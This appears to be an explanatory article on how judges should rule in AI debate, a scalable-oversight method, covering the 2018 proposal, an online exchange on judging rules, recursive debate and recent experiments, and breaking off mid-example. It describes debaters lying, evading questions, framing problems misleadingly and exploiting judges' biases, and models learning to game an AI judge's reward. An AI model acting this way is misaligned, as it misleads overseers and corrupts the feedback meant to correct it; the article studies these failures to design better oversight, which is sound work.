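# How judges should weigh arguments and credibility in AI debate

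## What does the judge in an AI debate decide?

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions the supervisor could not settle alone. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model. The judge reads the exchange and gives a verdict, which developers can use as the answer to the question, as a reward for training the debaters, or both.

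Debate is one approach to scalable oversight, the problem of giving AI systems accurate feedback when human judges have limited skill and time (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, 2025). *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) gives the example of a developer who wants to train a language model to work out which laws a company has broken from hundreds of pages of records. Grading the model's answers properly would require reading the records and knowing the law, and nobody can do that for every answer in a training run.

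In the standard technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's responses, and training makes responses like the highly rated ones more common. Raters can only reward what they notice. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that people often favour flattering or persuasive responses over truthful ones, which rewards a model for pleasing them at the expense of accuracy. Debate adds an opponent that is rewarded for telling the judge what is wrong with the response.

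### The 2018 proposal

The idea comes from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), written at OpenAI. The paper starts with how hard different tasks are to supervise. A person can demonstrate some tasks, and can judge others without being able to perform them, such as a simulated robot's backflip. Answers are harder to supervise when their flaws are too subtle for the judge to spot, though a second system might help by pointing the flaws out. But an alleged flaw may itself be mistaken, and so may the objection to it. Debate is meant to let this exchange continue until the judge has enough information to decide.

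Both debaters see a question and each states an answer (they may give the same one). They then take turns making brief statements, up to a limit. The judge reads everything and names a winner. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one debater gains the other loses. Irving and colleagues suggest instructing the judge that "the winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

In one worked example, Alice and Bob debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob would win if the debate stopped here. Alice objects that the judge can't go to Bali because their passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport service takes only two weeks. If Alice can't think of anything else that would change the judge's mind, she resigns and Bob wins.

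The judge may have felt sure of Bali before hearing about the passport, and then sure of Alaska before hearing about the expedited service. The judge's certainty is therefore no reason to stop the debate, which ends when a debater gives up or the statements run out. Most of what bears on the choice never comes up, such as Bali's beaches, Alaska's pleasant summers, and the fact that Hawaii is both warm and in the United States. The debaters follow a single line of argument, and the judge treats it as evidence about the lines they didn't pursue, assuming that a strong opponent would have picked a better objection if one existed. An odd consequence is that if Alice had used her second turn to say "no, Hawaii", she should lose, however good Hawaii is, because Bali was already a sufficient answer to Alaska.

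All of this rests on the claim by Irving and colleagues (2018) that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and not in others. If it holds, they hope that at equilibrium, where neither debater can do better by changing strategy, both will tell the truth as convincingly as they can. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* objects that debate assumes one of the two systems is truthful, when oversight matters most where nobody knows whether to trust any system. Irving and colleagues would presumably answer that the training is meant to produce honesty. That reply is fair for the end of training but weaker for the beginning, when both debaters may be wrong and the judge can at best pick the less bad answer. Michael (2024), in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, said that the problem of choosing between two wrong answers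 in a way that still pushes the model in the right direction is "a little bit underexplored".

The proposal also came with a theorem. Replace the judge with an algorithm $H$ that runs in polynomial time (roughly, one that stays fast as questions get longer). If a single system offers an answer $x$ to a question $q$ and the judge checks it, the method covers the class NP, problems whose answers are easy to check once somebody has found them. Add an opponent who may make any reply $y$, and Alice wins only if

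$$\exists x\, \forall y:\ H(q,x,y)=1,$$

that is, if she has a statement that survives every possible reply. Each further turn adds another "there exists" or "for all". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play solves every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy only, since it assumes a judge who never errs and debaters with unlimited computing power. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) goes over the same result and argues that research on scalable oversight should centre on learning. What a judge can certify in principle is a separate matter from what a model will learn from the judge's verdicts.

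The only formal experiment in the 2018 paper used images of handwritten digits. The debaters saw the whole image, and the judge, a small image classifier, saw only six pixels. With random pixels, the classifier was right 59.4% of the time. When the debaters took turns choosing the pixels and the liar had to name a false digit in advance, the honest side won on 88.9% of images. Without that commitment, it won on 74.4%. The debaters didn't argue in words, so the experiment differs greatly from a debate about company law, but it supports the rule behind the Hawaii example that a liar who can change the story is much harder to beat.

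### Two jobs for one verdict

In the holiday debate, a judge who declares "Bob wins" appears to be both choosing Bali and rewarding Bob for how he argued. The original proposal depended mainly on the reward. Irving and colleagues note that after training, a user can take a system's opening answer and skip the debate. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) similarly distinguish oversight as a training method that makes honesty the best policy from oversight as a check that catches falsehoods while the system is in use.

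A judge's verdicts can be accurate without giving AI systems any incentive to be honest. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues describe an extreme case called OpenTrust, in which an AI system picks whichever answer it likes and the judge always believes it. On easy questions, current models mostly pick correct answers, so the verdicts would mostly be accurate. But the system would have no reason to prefer the truth, because a lie would get the same reward. Sudhir and colleagues therefore measure how much better a system does by arguing for the true answer than for a false one. If the judge gives probability 0.8 to the true answer when a system argues for it, and 0.6 to the false answer when a system argues for that, the advantage of honesty is $\log(0.8)-\log(0.6)\approx 0.29$. Under OpenTrust, both probabilities are 1, so the advantage is zero.

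Irving and colleagues suggest that judges punish a misleading statement once the opponent has exposed it, even if the debate then fails to answer the question. Suppose Alice, who is arguing for a holiday in Alaska, shows that Bob invented a two-week passport service. Ruling against Bob helps teach debaters not to invent facts, though it does not show that Alaska is the better holiday.

What the judge decides depends on the form of the verdict, which may be a chosen answer, a named winner or a credence (the probability the judge gives to a claim). *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on work at New York University and the AI company Anthropic, describes a protocol in which training rewards each debater according to the judge's credence. A judge who is 75% confident in A's answer gives A a small reward and B a small penalty. A judge may think that A argued much better and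 still report 50–50 because A never made a complete case. That report is honest about what the judge knows, but it gives A no reward for arguing better. People disagree about whether the judge should reward A for that.

Graded verdicts can also discourage gambling. Irving and colleagues observe that a debater who is losing a win-or-lose game has reason to gamble, perhaps on a misleading claim that will probably fail but might work. They suggest giving Alice a score between −1 and 1 and Bob the opposite score, so that a gamble that worsens the average result also lowers the gambler's average score.

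Errors also matter differently for the two jobs. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that a judge who approves a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while a judge who rejects a right answer only withholds a reward. Two equally accurate judges could therefore differ greatly in how well they train a model.

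Style can also sway the judge. Liu and colleagues had 369 people each judge one AI-written debate about a detective story with a known culprit. In most of the debates, the researchers had one side's speeches rewritten to exploit a bias, using extra length, jargon, logical fallacies or an early anchoring claim. The evidence in the story stayed the same, yet verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether it accused the culprit or an innocent suspect. The team kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one AI judge, so this is the effect of manipulation selected to work. If honest and dishonest debaters used such tricks equally, the judge's overall accuracy might hardly suffer, but debaters would still be rewarded for using them. Researchers call it judge hacking when a debater wins verdicts by exploiting the judge's systematic errors instead of by being right.

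Michael said in his talk that experiments had shown supervisors becoming more accurate, but the goal was to train more accurate models.

### Consultancy and the proposer-critic format

To test whether the opponent in a debate adds anything, researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for one answer and nobody argues back. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) credits this baseline to a 2023 study by Michael and colleagues, and notes that a person deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy. In the version used in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), the consultant tries to persuade the judge while the judge asks questions. If Bob alone were recommending Bali, the passport would come up only if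 the judge happened to think of it.

In many experiments, the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues consider this a weak baseline, because if debate beats it, that shows little more than that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side on half the questions. Open consultancy avoids this problem by letting the consultant argue for the answer it reached itself.

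In the proposer-critic format, one system produces an answer and a second, the critic, assesses it. Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree or disagree, and both systems can win or lose. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used a more adversarial version, where any reward the critic wins comes out of the proposer's share. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge's verdicts supply the reward. They found that adding the critic made the judge harder to exploit.

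When Alice is the proposer and Bob is the critic, the judge decides whether Alaska is a correct answer instead of comparing it with Bali. A verdict of "no" would work well for training, but it wouldn't tell the traveller where to go.

### What a verdict may have to combine

At a minimum, the judge evaluates the debaters' answers. Kenton and colleagues told their judge to base the final decision only on whether the proposer's answer was correct. If it is, the proposer wins, whatever the quality of its reasoning, and the critique matters only if it helps the judge decide whether the answer is correct. On this approach, Bob should win if Bali is the better trip, even if he defended it badly.

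The judge can often assess an answer only through the claims made for it. In a debate about where to travel, one debater might say "your passport won't arrive in time" and the other might reply "expedited service takes two weeks." Either claim could be false even if the debater who made it is recommending the right destination. Irving and colleagues want a single exposed flaw to be enough to defeat an argument, even when the debater has offered several others. They expect people to find this hard. A judge who has just learned that a debater's weaker point was misleading may still believe the same debater's more moving one.

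Claims also differ in how much they prove. Knowing that a passport takes two weeks to arrive helps the case for a trip in June, but not for one this Friday. Some cases rest on several weak considerations, such as beaches, weather and cost. For these, Irving and colleagues propose that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if its speaker has overstated it. A debater could also summarise the balance of evidence and let the opponent challenge any part of the summary. They say this works perfectly when the considerations simply add up, but they are unsure about other cases.

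Nothing in the transcript proves that the expedited service exists. The judge must either check or take Bob's word for it, and how much his word should count depends on his credibility. Elasky and colleagues found that the choice between checking and trusting matters with AI judges. They tested five pairings of a stronger debating model with a weaker judge, and the critic helped in three. In the other two, judges checked answers much less often once a critic had spoken, and summarised the critic's disagreement as testimony when they should have verified it. The critics in those two pairings were also no better than the judges at telling right answers from wrong ones, so misplaced trust only partly explains the result.

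The judge can also consider what debaters concede or leave unsaid. Alice never denies that the expedited service takes two weeks, though in a zero-sum game denying it would have helped her. Irving and colleagues describe a clearer case, a game in which two people argue over whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal one pixel. If Alice states the colour of a pixel and Bob does not use his own pixel to show that she is lying, he has in effect admitted that she is right. Admitting ignorance is different. If Alice says that Alaska and Bali are too unlike to rank, the 2018 proposal would have the judge reward her, but only if she can defend that position against Bob. Without that condition, a debater could win every debate by claiming that nobody can know the answer.

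Finally, a debate may have more than one judge. To counter individual bias, Irving and colleagues suggested taking a majority vote or giving more weight to people who judge well. Carro and colleagues have since compared voting, weighted voting and deliberation. The choice of rule can decide the outcome. Suppose three judges hold credences of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.10 that Bali is a better trip than Alaska. A majority vote picks Bali, but the average credence is 0.40, which favours Alaska.

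A panel of voting judges is easy to confuse with another group of methods called "debate", in which several models discuss a question in rounds and then take a majority vote among themselves. Elasky and colleagues distinguish the two. Group discussion aims to improve the participating models' answers or reasoning, and it needs no outside judge to convince. Alice's sudden switch to Hawaii might be the most helpful remark in such a discussion, but she would lose the debate for it if the judge followed the 2018 rules.

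## Should the judge reward the correct answer or the better argument?

If a judge is told to reward whoever said the most useful true thing, it's still unclear what the judge should do when the debater with the right answer argues badly. Irving and colleagues (2018) saw that this matters most when the debaters are good but not perfect. They say the debaters' behaviour near equilibrium depends on how much the judge values hearing a better argument compared with having flaws pointed out, but they don't say what that balance should be.

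Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, discussed this problem in a 2020 post called "How should AI debate be judged?" He was willing to grant that exposing a misleading argument is easier than making one, but he had doubts about the judge. Several researchers replied, including Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2018 proposal.

Demski wanted a judging rule to meet three conditions. First, telling the truth has to be the equilibrium, so that a debater who departs from it does worse. Second, the rule has to give a useful training signal before the debaters reach that equilibrium, or they may never reach it. Third, people have to be able to follow the rule, with some coaching, both while the debaters are still poor and once they are very good.

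His test case is a judge who can add only two numbers at a time and wants the sum of a long list. For example, the numbers 9, 4, 7, 2, 5, 8, 1 and 6 add up to 42. If Alice answers 42 and Bob answers 43, the judge can't tell who is right. The debaters are supposed to learn to split the list. Alice says that the first four numbers make 22 and the last four make 20, and the judge can confirm that these add up to 42. If Bob disputes the 22, the debate moves to the first four numbers and then to a single pair, 9 and 4, which the judge can add. A good judging rule would give debaters a reason to argue like this.

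### Pick the side more likely to be right

The most obvious rule is that judges honestly say which answer they now think is more likely. Demski thought this rule would be ideal if it worked, but he expected it to fail both early and late in training.

Alice's claim that the first four numbers make 22 is evidence only if Bob would have exposed it had it been false. Early on, Bob can't do that, and his objections are as unreliable as her claims. An honest judge therefore learns nothing from the split and doesn't change the verdict, so Alice gets no reward for arguing in the right way. Demski compared this to high-school debate, where the issues are familiar and judges who voted on their sincere opinions would rarely reward a good speech.

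Catching a lie may not help the judge find the correct answer either. Suppose Alice defends 42 by saying that the halves add up to 23 and 19. Both subtotals are wrong, but the errors cancel, so 42 is still correct. Bob shows that the first half adds up to 22. An honest judge now knows that Alice is careless or dishonest, but has no reason to think that the total is 43. When both debaters are bad, an error by one is weak evidence that the other is right.

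Late in training, the judge may trust the first answer when it shouldn't. Demski assumed that Alice answers first and Bob must then give a different answer. If training has gone well, Alice gives the correct answer and Bob has to defend a false one. Suppose the judge has found that first answers are right 95% of the time. Bob would object whatever Alice said, so his objection alone is no evidence, and the judge stays at 95%. If Alice then gives a false answer, such as 43, the judge still starts at 95%, and Bob's true objection sounds like all his earlier false ones. Irving and colleagues had described a cycle that could occur in training, in which the debaters become honest and forget how to expose lies, and then one of them goes back to lying and wins for a while. A judge that trusts first answers would make it easier for the lying debater to win.

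Distrusting both debaters doesn't solve the problem, because the judge then has only unverified subtotals and one or two sums of pairs, which aren't enough to determine the total. Demski acknowledged that a moderately trusting judge might do better, but he wanted to see an argument for that.

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, defended honest judging in the comments. She proposed addressing the weak early signal by first training the system on human debates or other data on human behavior, rather than through the verdict. She also suggested a graded reward. If the judge gives Alice's answer probability $p_1$ and Bob's $p_2$, Alice receives $p_1-p_2$ and Bob receives $p_2-p_1$. With probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2, Alice gains 0.5 and Bob loses 0.5. The graded reward could well help a system through its early mistakes, but it does less to correct a judge who has come to trust whoever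 answers first. Demski replied that if the signal is poor both when debaters are very dishonest and when they are very honest, someone has to show that it is good in between.

### Count unanswered claims as established

School debaters often follow a different rule, under which a claim or refutation stands unless the other side refutes it. This solves one of the honest judge's problems, because Alice gets credit for her 22 and 20 if Bob doesn't refute them.

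But nobody can answer the last speaker, so Bob only has to wait and finish with "the first four numbers make 23". His claim then counts as established and Alice's total falls. Demski called this a terrible rule and didn't analyse it further.

Later in the thread he addressed a related weakness. Debaters who know when the debate will end can save their indefensible claims for the final turn. He suggested giving the debate the same chance of ending after every turn, so that a false claim faces the same expected scrutiny whenever a debater makes it. If that chance is one in ten, a debater always expects nine more turns. Some debates would still end on a lie, though, and a rule that lets unanswered claims stand would count the lie as established. Having both debaters speak at once, which Irving and colleagues suggest as a way to fix unfair turn order, doesn't solve this problem either. If Alice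 says 22 and Bob says 23 in the same final turn, both claims go unanswered and both stand.

### The first debater to state a falsehood loses

In the 2018 holiday example, Alice loses if she abandons Alaska for Hawaii, because switching counts as admitting defeat. Demski took this to suggest a stricter rule, under which the first debater to say something false loses. "False" here means that the judge thinks it is wrong, perhaps after hearing the opponent's arguments. If the judge doesn't catch either debater saying something false, the one who seems more likely to be right wins.

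Under this rule, the judge gives more weight to the arguments than to the answer. Alice would lose for wrongly claiming that the halves add up to 23 and 19, even though her total of 42 is right. Demski liked the rule at first because it seemed to train debaters to stay honest for longer and longer. Then he noticed that a debater could gain by saying nothing.

Suppose Alice and Bob are debating the sum of eight numbers. Alice answers 43 and refuses to explain. Bob answers 42 and splits it into subtotals of 22 and 20. Alice says that he is lying but doesn't say where. The judge can't tell that 43 is wrong without adding all eight numbers, because Alice has made no smaller claim to check. Bob's subtotals don't help him, because the judge isn't allowed to assume that Alice would have exposed a false one. Having caught neither debater in a lie, the judge gives an honest opinion and picks Alice,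 because first answers are usually right. Explaining an answer therefore adds risk without improving a debater's chances, so the winning strategy is to refuse to explain.

Human debaters had already behaved like this. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, described experiments at OpenAI in the second half of 2019 in which one person defended the correct answer to a question, usually a physics puzzle, and another defended a wrong one. In free-form debates, the dishonest debater could often ignore a question or pretend not to understand it. In one debate about a melting iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice varied in density. The dishonest debater asked what that meant and then asked a new question instead of answering. The team found these debates unreliable even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them.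 They did not report how often evasion worked, but it was common enough that they redesigned the format.

In the new format, each debater had to make a constructive case in every round and could attack the other's. The team told judges to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest. Anyone exposed as a liar therefore lost, and anything both debaters accepted counted as true. Barnes and colleagues thought looking for evidence of a lie could be much easier than weighing the overall strength of two cases.

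Barnes and colleagues knew that the assumption that one debater is honest might be false, but they argued that it does no harm at equilibrium. If honesty beats every dishonest strategy more than half the time, the best strategy is to be honest, and how the judge rules between two liars doesn't matter. This defence doesn't cover early training, when two unreliable debaters will often meet. If Alice says 43, Bob says 41, and Alice exposes an error in Bob's halves, a judge who assumes that one of them is honest will conclude that the answer is 43. Barnes and colleagues said that they hadn't fully worked out how the assumption would affect machine learning.

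### Treat unchallenged claims as defensible

In his reply to Demski, Christiano made the judge's trust depend on how much debate was left. When there is no time left, the judge makes a best guess. When there is time for $N+1$ more rounds and nobody challenges anything, the judge assumes that each debater could have defended every statement in a debate of length $N$. If somebody challenges a statement, the debaters use the remaining time to resolve the dispute.

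A debater who refuses to explain an answer now loses. Suppose Alice answers 43 and won't explain, while Bob answers 42 and splits it into 22 and 20. If Alice doesn't challenge his subtotals, the judge assumes that Bob could have defended them, adds them and rules for him. If she challenges the 22, Bob splits it into 13 and 9, and the debate soon reaches a sum the judge can check, such as 9 + 4 = 13. Christiano said explicitly that a debater who justifies a claim should beat one who neither justifies anything nor challenges the justification.

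Having the last word also loses most of its advantage, because the judge doesn't presume a claim is true if it came too late to be challenged. If a debater says "X because Y and Z" with no time left, Christiano thinks the judge shouldn't accept X unless Y, Z and the inference are all self-evident. Otherwise the judge should go back to what seemed likely before the claim and stay unsure.

It is less clear how much the judge should infer from an opponent's silence. Suppose Alice splits 43 into 23 and 20, so that she and Bob disagree only about the first four numbers, and then time runs out. The judge can't add four numbers, so 22 and 23 look equally good. Christiano agreed that the judge can learn less from an unresolved disagreement as the remaining time shrinks, and nothing when no time is left. He wrote that it was "basically the open research question" what to conclude when two conflicting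 answers are both defensible in a debate of a given length.

His rule can also lead the judge to trust claims that don't deserve it. Early in training, Bob may leave Alice's false 23 unchallenged because he hasn't learned to spot the error, and the judge then rewards her. Christiano accepted that the assumption is false at the start. Even at the end, he said, the judge knows only that neither debater expects to win by much if the debate continues. He expected dishonest claims to do well until opponents learned to challenge them. That may be tolerable, but the rule depends on opponents learning to find flaws at least as fast as debaters learn to hide them.

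Demski complained that the reply covered only debates in which nobody challenges anything. Christiano referred him to OpenAI's 2019 rules, under which the judge decides the whole debate on the one claim in dispute. He added that under newer rules, then unpublished, the debate would return to the original question afterwards, and a debater who had said something untenable about it would be penalized. He also didn't think greater precision was urgent. In practice, his team told judges to assume that both answers were reasonable, and the more helpful debater usually won.

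Christiano thinks this rule and honest judging favour the same answer at equilibrium. If debate works, the judge will always favour the better answer at that point, and a judge who knows that debate works will honestly believe that answer. The rules differ in what they reward before equilibrium.

Some of the disagreement was about what debate is for. Demski came to think he could answer all his concerns if debate were limited to less ambitious uses, where judges are not expected to settle arguments too large for them to read. Kosoy thought this would still be worth having, since a system might find understandable explanations far faster than people could. Honest judging looks much safer in such cases because the judge can assess the whole argument. Christiano said he mostly cared about the ambitious version, in which the judge never sees most of the argument and so needs some rule for unchecked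 claims.

### Removing the advantage of answering first

Much of the undeserved trust in Demski's examples comes from the order of the answers. Irving and colleagues had worried instead that speaking first or second might be an advantage. They suggested playing each debate twice with the roles swapped, or giving the disadvantaged side extra points, as in the board game Go. Extra points could even out how often each debater wins, but they wouldn't help the judge notice when the first answer is wrong.

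Demski proposed showing the judge both answers, 42 and 43, without revealing who answered first. He thought this mostly solved his problem, but he also saw that the debaters might reveal the order themselves. Alice could argue that 43 is the sort of answer someone would pick after seeing 42. If the debaters can inspect each other's internal workings, which might be desirable for other reasons, she could even prove that Bob had seen her answer.

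Kosoy's version of secrecy requires a more complicated game with four AI systems. Two give answers and then drop out, and the other two debate those answers. A coin toss, which only the answerers see, makes one answerer the proponent and the other the opponent. The proponent's reward is the probability the judge assigns to its answer, and the opponent loses the same amount. The debaters can inspect each other but not the answerers, so they can't show the judge which answer came from the proponent.

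The debaters could also answer at the same time. But both are usually copies of one neural network, so they will often give the same answer and have nothing to argue about. Rohin Shah, who later co-wrote the 2026 paper by Kenton and colleagues, suggested sampling again until the answers differ, or moving on to another question. He said training is probably finished if nearly all the answers are the same.

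Demski wasn't convinced, because two copies of a poor network will agree on poor answers, and moving on to another question would leave those errors uncorrected. Adding random noise might not help for long, since the network could learn to ignore it. Shah replied that this was an ordinary exploration problem. Developers could reward variety at first and gradually withdraw the reward, or sample unusual answers more often and correct for that in training. Demski agreed that some version of this would probably work.

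Kosoy's simplest suggestion was to ask yes-or-no questions and assign the sides. For example, Alice must argue that the list adds up to 42, and Bob must argue that it doesn't. If the developers assign sides at random, the judge has no reason to trust either one in advance. Demski thought this basically answered his concern, but he still worried that questions that look binary often have answers like "it depends" or "both are wrong", a point he credited to Misha Yagudin. Debaters who have to argue yes or no might spend their time arguing about what the question means.

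Assigning sides also gives up a strength that Irving and colleagues saw in their version of debate, where nobody has to lie because both debaters may choose the true answer. When sides are assigned, one debater often has to defend a falsehood, so both debaters telling the truth can't be the equilibrium. Demski said the important question is then whether enough debate will convincingly expose the false side.

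### Defending unrelated claims

Scott Garrabrant, another alignment researcher, asked why the debaters should answer the same question at all. Demski relayed the idea but warned that he might be leaving out parts of it.

In Demski's version, two teams defend different claims, which may be unrelated. Alice's team might defend the claim that the list adds up to 42, while Bob's team defends the claim that Alaska is a better place for a June holiday than Bali. Each team has one player who defends its own claim and one who criticises the other team's case, and the judge decides which team did better.

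This is the purest form of judging the argument. Neither side answers first, so the judge can't simply trust whoever did. The two sides will almost never make the same claim, and the judge doesn't have to decide whether their claims conflict. But the verdict no longer answers any question. Alice's team might win because it found a flaw in the case for Alaska, and the judge still wouldn't know what the list adds up to.

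Garrabrant gets around this by putting the question inside the claim. For example, a user who wants advice on building a rocket asks the trained system to defend the claim that the user will follow the first suggestion the system makes in its argument. Because the system has learned to make arguments that stand up to a critic, it should offer a suggestion that it can defend.

Chance also plays a larger part. If the claim about the list is true and the one about Alaska is false, Alice's team has the easier job in both halves of the debate. Luck should even out over many random pairings, but each verdict becomes a noisier measure of how well the teams argued. Judges could adjust for the difficulty only if they already knew which claims were true.

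One objection is that arguments about unrelated subjects are hard to compare. Demski replied that ordinary debates have the same difficulty, but it is less noticeable. In a debate about large-scale irrigation, one debater might give an engineer's answer about the flow of water, and the other an economist's answer about who should benefit from public works. The judge may struggle to say whether these answers contradict each other, let alone which argument is better. When the claims are unrelated, the difficulty is obvious, and the judge doesn't have to decide whether they conflict.

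Shah agreed that the case for debate's safety doesn't depend on a shared question. It needs evenly matched players with a reason to find flaws in each other's arguments, and Garrabrant's game has those. But he thought a shared question makes comparison meaningfully easier, though still hard. That seems right for irrigation if the judge has to choose which scheme to fund, because both the engineer's point and the economist's bear on the choice. The sum and the holiday have no such choice in common, so the judge has to fall back on some general standard of good argument. Kosoy added that the proposal doesn't address complacency. As the system's answers improve, a judge may get used to giving high marks and stop looking closely.

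### What recent protocols tell the judge

In most 2026 protocols, the judge decides whether one proposed answer is correct. In Kenton and colleagues' mathematics debates, the instructions also tell the judge to ignore persuasive language and, in the version where Alice (the proposer) may reply to Bob (the critic), to ignore who spoke last. They warn that Bob looks for flaws even in correct solutions. Unlike in a school debate, an unanswered objection therefore doesn't win by default.

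One instruction does concern the argument. If Alice relies on an advanced theorem without proving it, the judge must count her solution as incorrect, even if her final answer is correct, because she might be citing a result that doesn't exist. Alice therefore has to support any claim the judge can't check, and she gains nothing by refusing.

Demski worried that the judge might grow more trusting as Alice improved. That couldn't happen in Kenton and colleagues' experiment because they didn't update the judge during training, but it could happen with a human judge or an AI judge that developers kept retraining. Another of Demski's worries remains, because Bob's reward rises only when Alice's falls. By late in training, Bob rarely conceded that Alice was right, even when his prompt told him to confirm correct solutions, so the fact that he objected told the judge little.

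In the protocol of Elasky and colleagues, the judge also rules on a single answer, but the critic is free to agree with it, so the judge has no reason to assume that whoever speaks second is lying. The debaters speak simultaneously in each round, so neither gets the last word, and they can't change positions partway through. Carro and colleagues stay closer to the honest-opinion rule. They ask what judges believed before the debate, measure how the debate changes those beliefs, and test whether the change carries over to related topics.

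Kenton and colleagues also had the judge pick the better of two solutions, without a critic. In that preliminary test, the model learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge assessed one solution at a time, because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness. This is a reason to be cautious about rewarding whichever case looks better, although Garrabrant's game would have critics to point out the flaws.

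Judging only the answer also has a drawback, which Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose again that Alice says the list adds up to 42 because its halves make 23 and 19, and that Bob shows the 23 is wrong. A judge who rewards good argument can rule against Alice at once, but would reject a correct answer. A judge who rules on the answer alone must still find out whether 42 is right, but can no longer rely on Alice's working. Kenton and colleagues' judge could at least try to solve the problem itself, but a judge who can add only two numbers could not.

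## How can a verdict on one small claim settle a large argument?

A judge who can add only two numbers at a time can still rule on a long sum if the debaters narrow their disagreement to a single addition. The usual method is recursion, in which the debaters pick one claim they disagree about, then one of the claims that support it, and keep going until they reach something the judge can check. Whoever is right about that last claim wins the whole debate.

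Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, imagine this in a code review. Alice has written a large change to a program, and Bob says one function in it returns the wrong value for a certain input. Alice traces through the function to show that the value is right. Bob disputes one step of the trace, where the program uses a library (a package of ready-made code), saying the library doesn't behave as she claims. Alice cites the library's documentation, and Bob replies that it describes a different version from the one in use. The judge can look up the version quickly, without understanding the rest of Alice's code.

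### Halving a list of 1,024 numbers

Irving and colleagues (2018) use recursion to count the prime numbers in a huge range. Alice gives the total and the count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the half counts is wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and they continue until only one number is left and the judge checks whether it is prime.

The same procedure works for Demski's long sums. Suppose a list of 1,024 numbers adds up to 5,000, but Alice says 5,001. She has to give a subtotal for each half, and the judge checks that the two add up to 5,001. At least one subtotal must then be wrong. Say she gives 2,480 and 2,521, but the second half adds up to 2,520. Bob picks the second half, and Alice has to split her 2,521 in the same way. Each split halves the disputed part of the list, so after nine splits only two numbers are left. By then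 Alice might be claiming that a 7 and a 4 add up to 12. The judge looks at the two numbers, adds them, and rules for Bob.

The judge has done ten additions, nine to check Alice's splits and one to check the final pair. Adding up the whole list would have taken 1,023. For a list of about a million numbers, the judge would need only 20.

Spreading the error around doesn't help Alice. If she makes one half 5 too high and the other 4 too low, Bob can attack either. If she gives the true total and true subtotals, she wins whichever half Bob picks, because every claim he can challenge is true.

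### When one check is enough

The final sum settles the debate only if each split is valid, meaning that the smaller claims would establish the larger one if they were true. With sums, the judge checks this by adding the subtotals. In a debate about physics or law, the hardest thing to judge may be whether the smaller claims support the larger one.

Bob also has to know which half is wrong. If only one subtotal is false at each split and Bob guesses, he will follow the error through all nine splits once in 512 attempts. The judge would do just as well checking one of the 512 pairs at random. A correct final sum is therefore strong evidence for Alice's total only if Bob was able to find an error and wanted to. Bob may be unable to find one if the argument is too large for either debater to search, which is the problem of obfuscated arguments.

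The judge must also be right about the last claim, since nothing else in the debate can make up for a mistake there. Irving and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never studied. Alice says the proof is wrong and that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. By calling it the first mistake, she accepts everything before it, so she can't dispute earlier results when Bob relies on them. The debate may end with the judge deciding whether a conclusion follows from three agreed statements full of unfamiliar terms. Irving and colleagues expected this to make readers uneasy, and they asked whether people are good at checking such inferences and whether a debater could slip in a step that looks logical but isn't.

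Even a perfect check tests Alice's argument rather than her answer, so she loses if she supports a correct total with false subtotals. Well-trained debaters would avoid this, because if Alice knew the right total, she would also give the right subtotals.

### OpenAI's experiments with human debaters

In 2019, Barnes and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether people could make a method like this work outside arithmetic. They wanted judges to identify the right answer more than 90% of the time, after at most ten minutes of reading the debate and deciding. They took their questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful understanding but little mathematics. One is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts.

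The questions had to confuse attentive judges, but the debaters had to understand them well. A puzzle about slinkies caused trouble because videos clearly showed what a slinky does, but nobody on the team could convincingly explain why. The honest debater could only have said that people knew the answer from observation, and the team didn't expect debate to work for answers like that.

At first, the debaters took turns writing messages of up to 350 characters, and workers hired online judged the transcripts. The team planned to compare these judges with people who had seen nothing and with people who had read a single explanation that might be right or wrong. They gave this up, partly because the workers rushed and partly because a small statistical advantage for honesty wouldn't have been enough. They wanted dishonest debaters to be at a clear and systematic disadvantage, and a 90% target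 let them check this quickly.

The free-form debates failed partly because dishonest debaters evaded points, and judges found it hard to remember which ones had been left unanswered. Debaters often repeated the most compelling part of their case instead of narrowing the disagreement.

Another reason was that the dishonest debater often controlled the framing, dividing the problem up in a misleading way and then making claims that were individually true but led to the wrong answer. Judges seemed to do worse when the honest debater spent the debate attacking this account than when the honest debater presented a case and the dishonest one had to attack it. Recursion on single claims can't fix this, because the fault is in how the claims fit together.

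### The rules for recursive debate

The team's new rules were meant to force the debaters to narrow their disagreement. Barnes and colleagues illustrate the rules with a debate about how many primes there are up to 20. Suppose Alice claims there are nine and Bob correctly objects that there are eight.

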